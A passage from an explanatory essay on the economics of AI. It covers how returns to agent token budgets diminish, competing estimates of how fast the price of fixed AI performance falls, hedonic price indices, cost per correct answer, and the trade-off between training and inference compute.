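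One reason for the slowdown may be that agents settle on an approach too early. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that further train other AI models. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, an agent made about 90% of its improvement in the first half of its token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents used their extra tokens to refine their initial strategy, even when the task called for a different one. A fresh session might start with a better strategy.

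Whether returns are logarithmic also depends on what we measure. AISI's sevenfold longer horizon for twenty times the tokens fits a power law with an exponent of about 0.65, and the figures for GPT-5 in Ord's article give an exponent of about 0.3. Both are diminishing returns, but they are far better than logarithmic. If each tenfold increase in tokens added only a fixed number of hours, an agent would need ten times the tokens to go from 14 hours to perhaps 20. For someone who wants long tasks done, the horizon is a more useful measure than a percentage score, which has to flatten eventually because it can't go above 100.

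### How long do high costs last?

Ord worries about inference costs partly because of how models are trained. Ord (2025) argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning brings poor returns except by letting models reason for longer. If he is right, further progress will require spending more on each use, and companies can't spread that cost over many uses as they can with the cost of training.

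His main estimate came from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. With 100 times as much inference compute, the model's score on AIME went from about 20% to about 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it went only from about 33% to about 66%. Treating the second slope as half the first, Ord concluded that matching 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. (The scores themselves give a factor of roughly 4,000, since the slope is slightly more than half.)

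In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning often makes new tasks possible by letting models take more steps, and that those steps cost money. But it doubts the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and Ord was reading slopes from a handful of points. Training methods have also probably improved since then. In one experiment, at a much smaller scale, a better reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one.

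Epoch AI's main objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, and in December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five per year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten per year. All the models in Ord's cost analysis were among the best available when they came out, so his chart couldn't show this fall.

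Both of them can be right. The most capable agent may cost more each year to run at its limit while last year's performance gets cheaper. Ord's lag between what agents can do and what people can afford then depends on the two rates together. If an agent starts out $K$ times too expensive to be worth using, and the cost of its performance falls by a factor of $f$ each year, the wait in years is

$$\frac{\ln K}{\ln f}$$

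On Ord's figures, o3 at $350 an hour would reach the human rate of $120 in about eight months if costs fell fivefold a year, and in under six months if they fell tenfold. An agent that started at ten times the human cost would take between one year and about a year and five months, and one that started at a hundred times the human cost would take only twice as long. So even if the starting cost keeps rising exponentially relative to the human cost, as Ord fears, the wait grows by only a fixed amount each year.

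That calculation holds only if costs keep falling, and Epoch AI gives reasons for caution. Much of the fall comes from small models trained to imitate larger ones. These small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, and there may be a size below which a model can't work as a general agent. A shortage of computing capacity could also raise prices. In a later analysis, Epoch AI considers one likely if current trends continue, especially for the long sessions that agents need. It expects the most capable systems to become more expensive, while cheaper models quickly catch up with what those systems can do today.

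## Why does the price of a fixed level of AI performance fall?

A given level of AI performance gets cheaper because hardware improves, newer programs need fewer operations, small models can now do what only large ones could do before, and competition cuts sellers' margins. Better programs and smaller models reduce the compute a fixed task takes, while cheaper hardware and thinner margins reduce only the price of that compute. Estimates of the total price drop range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, largely because they differ in what is held fixed.

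### How fast does the price fall?

In 2025, Epoch AI measured the price per token at a fixed benchmark score. For each score, it took the models that scored at least that high, kept each one that was cheaper than all those released before it, and fitted an exponential curve to their prices. Across six benchmarks, the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. Using only data from January 2024 onwards, the median was 200.

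Some of these trends depend on very few models. The steepest seems to be for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, where the price of a million tokens fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, based on four models. That is a fall of about 60-fold, and the annual rate of 900-fold assumes that prices keep falling at that pace for another five months. The fitted curve can also differ from the actual prices. The price of matching GPT-4's score on the same test fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, which is about 26-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure is 40-fold because its curve starts at $53 and ends at $0.08.

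*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a later Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, measures the cost of getting a task done. It found that this cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The report's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games. For one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI tracked the cost of answering a question with a model that scores at least 81.25% on the whole test, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*.

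Emberson and Roodman also found that the cost of a capability falls more slowly as it gets older. When a score is new, the cost of reaching it drops by about 66% a quarter, which would be a 75-fold drop over a year. Two years later it drops by 32% a quarter, or less than fivefold a year. This helps explain the very high rates in Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which started each trend with a model that had just set a record.

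In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest market price per token. Their main estimates cover models on the *price-performance frontier*, those for which no earlier model was both cheaper and better. For science questions, mathematics and software engineering, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. When they included models off the frontier, the estimated fall was smaller by almost a factor of two.

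They give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's 2025 figures: they count the extra tokens that newer models use, they leave out the market's first years, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. The extra tokens probably explain less of the difference than they seem to, because Epoch AI had already excluded reasoning models for their heavy token use. For the remaining models, it found that the cost of running a benchmark had fallen about as fast as the price per token, with the largest gap being 200-fold against 400-fold.

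### A price index for everything on sale

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) examined price changes as a statistical agency would, across the whole market and not only for the cheapest model at a given score. Agencies often track the price of each product from month to month, but this works badly for AI. If a company sells a model for $10 per million tokens and then releases a much better one at the same price, neither model's price has changed, so an index built this way misses the improvement.

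A *hedonic index* corrects for quality. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability estimate $\theta$ for each of 782 models and fitted the equation

$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\,\theta + \delta_t$$

Here $p$ is a model's list price per token in month $t$, $\beta$ is how much more buyers pay for extra capability, and $\delta_t$ is the general price level in that month for models of equal capability. The fall in $\delta_t$ is the fall in quality-adjusted prices.

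Between January 2025 and July 2026, the index that follows individual models fell by 7% a year. The hedonic index fell by about 40% a year, although the average list price of available models rose slightly. All of the hedonic index's decline came from better models arriving at similar prices, and half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the hedonic index didn't fall.

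A fall of 40% a year is only 1.7-fold, far below the other estimates. One reason is that Zhu averages over models that nobody looking for the lowest price would buy. But the lowest prices in the same data didn't fall very fast either. The lowest price for any model above the median capability of January 2025 fell 1.6-fold a year, and above the 75th percentile it fell 2.3-fold. Zhu's data also cover a later period than the other estimates, which probably explains some of the difference.

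| What is priced | What is held fixed | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token from the cheapest model, reasoning models excluded | A benchmark score | November 2021 to February 2025 | 50-fold (median) |
| An answer, by the cheapest route | A benchmark score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| A benchmark run, on the price-performance frontier | A benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
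| A token, averaged over benchmarked models | Estimated capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

### Cheaper tokens, dearer answers

The price of a token and the price of a task can move in opposite directions. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, takes the cost-of-pass formula and splits the cost of an attempt into a price and a quantity:

$$\text{cost per correct answer} = \frac{p \times T}{A}$$

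where $p$ is the price per token, $T$ is the number of tokens per answer, and $A$ is the share of answers that are right. Suppose an old model charges $10 per million tokens, uses 2,000 tokens per answer and is right half the time. A correct answer costs 4 cents. Its successor charges $2 per million, uses 20,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time. Tokens are now 80% cheaper, but a correct answer costs 5 cents.

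Gundlach and colleagues found that while tokens generally got cheaper, the cost of running the best models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. They cite OpenAI's o3, which in its most expensive setting cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a predecessor of the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes the two trends together as a challenge for people who need to test AI systems and prepare for what they can do.

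The price of a given score can fall while the price of the best available performance rises. For example, this year's best model might reach 50% for $100. If next year reaching 50% costs $15 and the best model reaches 80% for $500, the price of a 50% score has fallen nearly sevenfold, while the best available performance costs five times as much.

For the market as a whole, nobody has shown that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task is falling. Zhu calculated three versions of a per-task index, with different starting months and statistical windows. They give a rise of 36% a year, a rise of 120% and a fall of 38%, and the margin of error of each includes zero. Zhu therefore withdrew a per-task result that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

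The data were too weak to answer the question. Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model used per task, made in the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The per-task data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold fall. A company that always switches to the cheapest adequate model may have seen such a fall even if the average price per task has hardly changed.

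### Why the performance scale matters

Every estimate also depends on how performance is measured. Zhu checked ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones on the capability scale. Nine could be tested, and six of those behaved differently for models released in different years, which might mean that some models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models (the correlation was 0.998), but it reduced the estimated annual fall in price from 59% to 32% in the version of the index that uses the capability estimates without adjustment.

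The ranking of models can stay the same while the distances between them change. A hedonic index multiplies the gain in capability by the price buyers pay for a unit of it. Removing the six benchmarks roughly halved that price but hardly changed the measured gain. Knowing only which model is better isn't enough to build a price index, just as knowing only the order of outcomes wasn't enough to score a gamble.

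Whether cheap models are catching up with the frontier can also depend on the scale. Suppose the cheap models go from 50% to 90% on a test in a year while the best models go from 90% to 99%. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 9, but the cheap models go from making five times as many mistakes as the best ones to making ten times as many. Someone who checks every answer by hand would probably care more about the gap in percentage points, while someone who wants to leave a system running unattended would care more about the ratio of mistakes.

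### Separating the causes

The fall in price can be written as a product:

$$\text{fall in price} = \text{hardware} \times \text{algorithms} \times \text{margins}$$

Gundlach and colleagues took the hardware factor from an existing estimate of trends in AI chips and worked out the other two by comparing the prices of *open-weight* and closed models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the companies that host one compete directly and can't charge much more than it costs them to run it. The developer of a closed model faces less competition. They therefore attributed the fall in open-weight prices to technical progress and any faster fall in closed prices to shrinking margins. They then divided the open-weight trend by the fall in hardware prices, which left about threefold a year for algorithms.

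In a hypothetical example, closed models get 6 times cheaper in a year, open-weight models get 4 times cheaper, and hardware performance per dollar rises by a third. Margins then account for a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) in the sixfold fall, hardware for a factor of 4/3, and algorithms for the remaining factor of 3.

In this example, only the factor of 3 comes from a fixed task taking fewer operations. The hardware and margin factors together halve the price of the same operations. Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress broadly enough to include better training data and smaller models trained from larger ones.

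The estimate for algorithms is whatever remains after accounting for the other two factors, so any error about hardware affects it. Counting the operations a chip can perform may understate how much chips have improved at running AI agents, because that also depends on memory and on communication between chips. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity in operations grew 2.6-fold. These figures measure total capacity, not price. But if hardware had a similar uncounted improvement in the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, the contribution of algorithms would be less than threefold.

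The evidence on margins is mixed. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* found that open models had smaller and more regular price falls, and suggests that cheap open models pushed down the prices of later closed ones around May 2024. Gundlach and colleagues saw a sudden price drop among models that score between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, but not among open-weight models. Emberson and Roodman think a new capability may sell at a scarcity premium until competitors catch up, which would fit the fast early falls they measured. But in 2025, Epoch AI looked for evidence of shrinking margins and found nothing clear.

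In September 2022, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3 from $60 to $20 per million tokens, according to Epoch AI's data. The model's score hadn't changed, so the cut must have come from cheaper or better-run hardware, or from a lower profit margin.

By September 2024, the model Llama 3.2 3B could outscore GPT-3 on the general-knowledge test MMLU at a price of 8 cents per million tokens, 1/750 of GPT-3's original price. GPT-3 has 175 billion *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training, and the Llama model has about 3 billion. The number of operations per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the smaller size alone accounts for a factor of almost 60. The remaining factor of 13 comes from everything else, including hardware and margins.

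Developers can get high scores from a small model by training it on more or better data, or by having it imitate a larger model, which is called *distillation*. A *mixture-of-experts* model makes each token cheaper without making the whole model smaller, because each token passes through only some of the model's parts. Gundlach and colleagues found such models on much of the open-weight frontier at moderate and high costs, whereas ordinary models were cheaper for low scores. They warn that many mixture-of-experts models are also newer, so the design may not explain all of their advantage.

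### How fast do algorithms improve?

The threefold figure is for the operations needed to run a model. By informal estimates, the compute needed to train a model to a given score falls by as much as 16- to 60-fold a year. These estimates mostly measure how little compute a developer needs to catch up with a level others have already reached. That developer can train on the earlier model's answers, copy its published methods and aim at existing benchmarks. The compute used to produce these is not counted in the new model's training compute. The first developer to reach the level could not have saved nearly as much.

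The rate of price decline also varies within a single dataset. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. An average rate therefore depends heavily on which scores an analyst includes.

An algorithm's advantage can also grow with the scale of training, as the advantage of an $n \log n$ program over an $n^2$ program grows with the input. Suppose that a score which takes $C$ operations to reach with an old training method takes $C^{0.9}$ with a new one. The new method saves

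$$\frac{C}{C^{0.9}} = C^{0.1}$$

This is a factor of 100 for $C = 10^{20}$ and 316 for $C = 10^{25}$. Measured progress would then keep rising as companies trained larger models, even if nobody invented anything new. A company that trains only small models would gain less than the published rate.

### How much progress comes from spending more?

We can also hold the price fixed and measure how scores rise. Gundlach and colleagues fitted one curve to scores over time and another that also accounted for the cost of running the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, progress at a fixed cost was about half as fast as progress overall. In mathematics and software engineering, higher spending was associated with a much smaller share of the improvement, perhaps because reinforcement learning had helped more there without directly making the models more expensive to run.

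This doesn't quite mean that higher spending caused half of the progress on GPQA Diamond. Training improved at the same time as spending rose, as in Ord's comparison of two versions of Claude Sonnet, so a statistical model can't cleanly separate their effects.

Training compute also explains a large part of the best scores. Matthias Mertens and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined 809 language models and estimated how much of their benchmark performance came from training compute. According to OODA Loop's summary, *AI isn't getting smarter, it's getting more power hungry*, frontier models depend mostly on more computing power and less on smarter algorithms. A model that improves because of a larger training run has still improved, so the headline goes too far. The finding is compatible with fast algorithmic progress below the frontier, because better algorithms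 can make last year's score much cheaper to reach while companies that want a record still have to train on a larger scale.

### Exchanging training for inference

Training compute can reduce the compute a model needs on each later task. Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* by training AlphaZero-type programs to play the board game Hex. These programs choose moves by combining a trained network with a search through possible continuations. For the same strength of play, a tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed during the game by a factor of about fifteen, until the search could not be made any smaller.

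The closest comparable figure for language models is much less favorable. Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that ten times as much reinforcement learning replaces only about a threefold increase in inference, though Epoch AI doubts this estimate. It covers only one kind of training and one model, so it isn't a general rate.

How much training is worthwhile depends on this rate and on how often people will use the model. Suppose multiplying training compute by $r$ divides the inference compute per task by $r^a$. Jones's result corresponds to an $a$ of about 1.18, and Ord's to 0.5. Let $T$ be the training compute and $I$ the inference compute over all future uses. Raising $T$ by 1% costs $0.01\,T$ and saves about $0.01\,a\,I$, so the total is lowest when

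$$T = a\,I$$

A developer should therefore use 1.18 operations on training for every later operation at Jones's rate, or half an operation at Ord's. If the developer expects ten times as much use, training compute and the total compute for later use should both rise, while the compute per task should fall. Training is again amortized over many uses, but here the number of uses also determines how good a method is worth preparing.

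More training doesn't automatically make a model cheaper to run. When developers want the best score from a given amount of training compute, they usually increase both the model's size and the amount of data. Gundlach and colleagues approximate the number of parameters as growing with the square root of training compute, so a hundred times more compute produces a model ten times larger, which needs ten times as many operations per token. To make a fixed score cheaper through more training, a developer has to keep the model small and train it on more data than would give the best score for that training compute.

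In an example with invented figures, a large model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens. A small model has 50 billion parameters and needs 8 trillion tokens to reach the same score. A common approximation is that training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, and running the model takes 2. Training therefore takes $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations for the large model and twice as many for the small one.

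If each answer is 2,000 tokens long, the large model takes 400 trillion operations to produce it and the small one takes 200 trillion. The extra training therefore pays for itself after

$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{24}}{2 \times 10^{14}} = 6 \text{ billion answers}$$

| Answers produced | Large model, operations per answer including training | Small model, operations per answer including training |
|---|---|---|
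| 1 billion | 1,600 trillion | 2,600 trillion |
| 6 billion | 600 trillion | 600 trillion |
| 60 billion | 420 trillion | 240 trillion |

A laboratory that needs a million answers for one experiment should train the large model, but a company that answers a billion questions a day would break even on the small one in less than a week.

Distillation makes the cost of a small model harder to calculate, because the small model learns from a larger one. If the large model already exists and has earned back its training cost, that training adds nothing to the cost of the small one, but if a developer built it only as a teacher, its training cost counts and raises the number of answers needed to break even. Which case applies can't be determined from the price per token. Hindustan Times cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020,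 so some of the fall in the price of using a small model may depend on rising spending on earlier large models.
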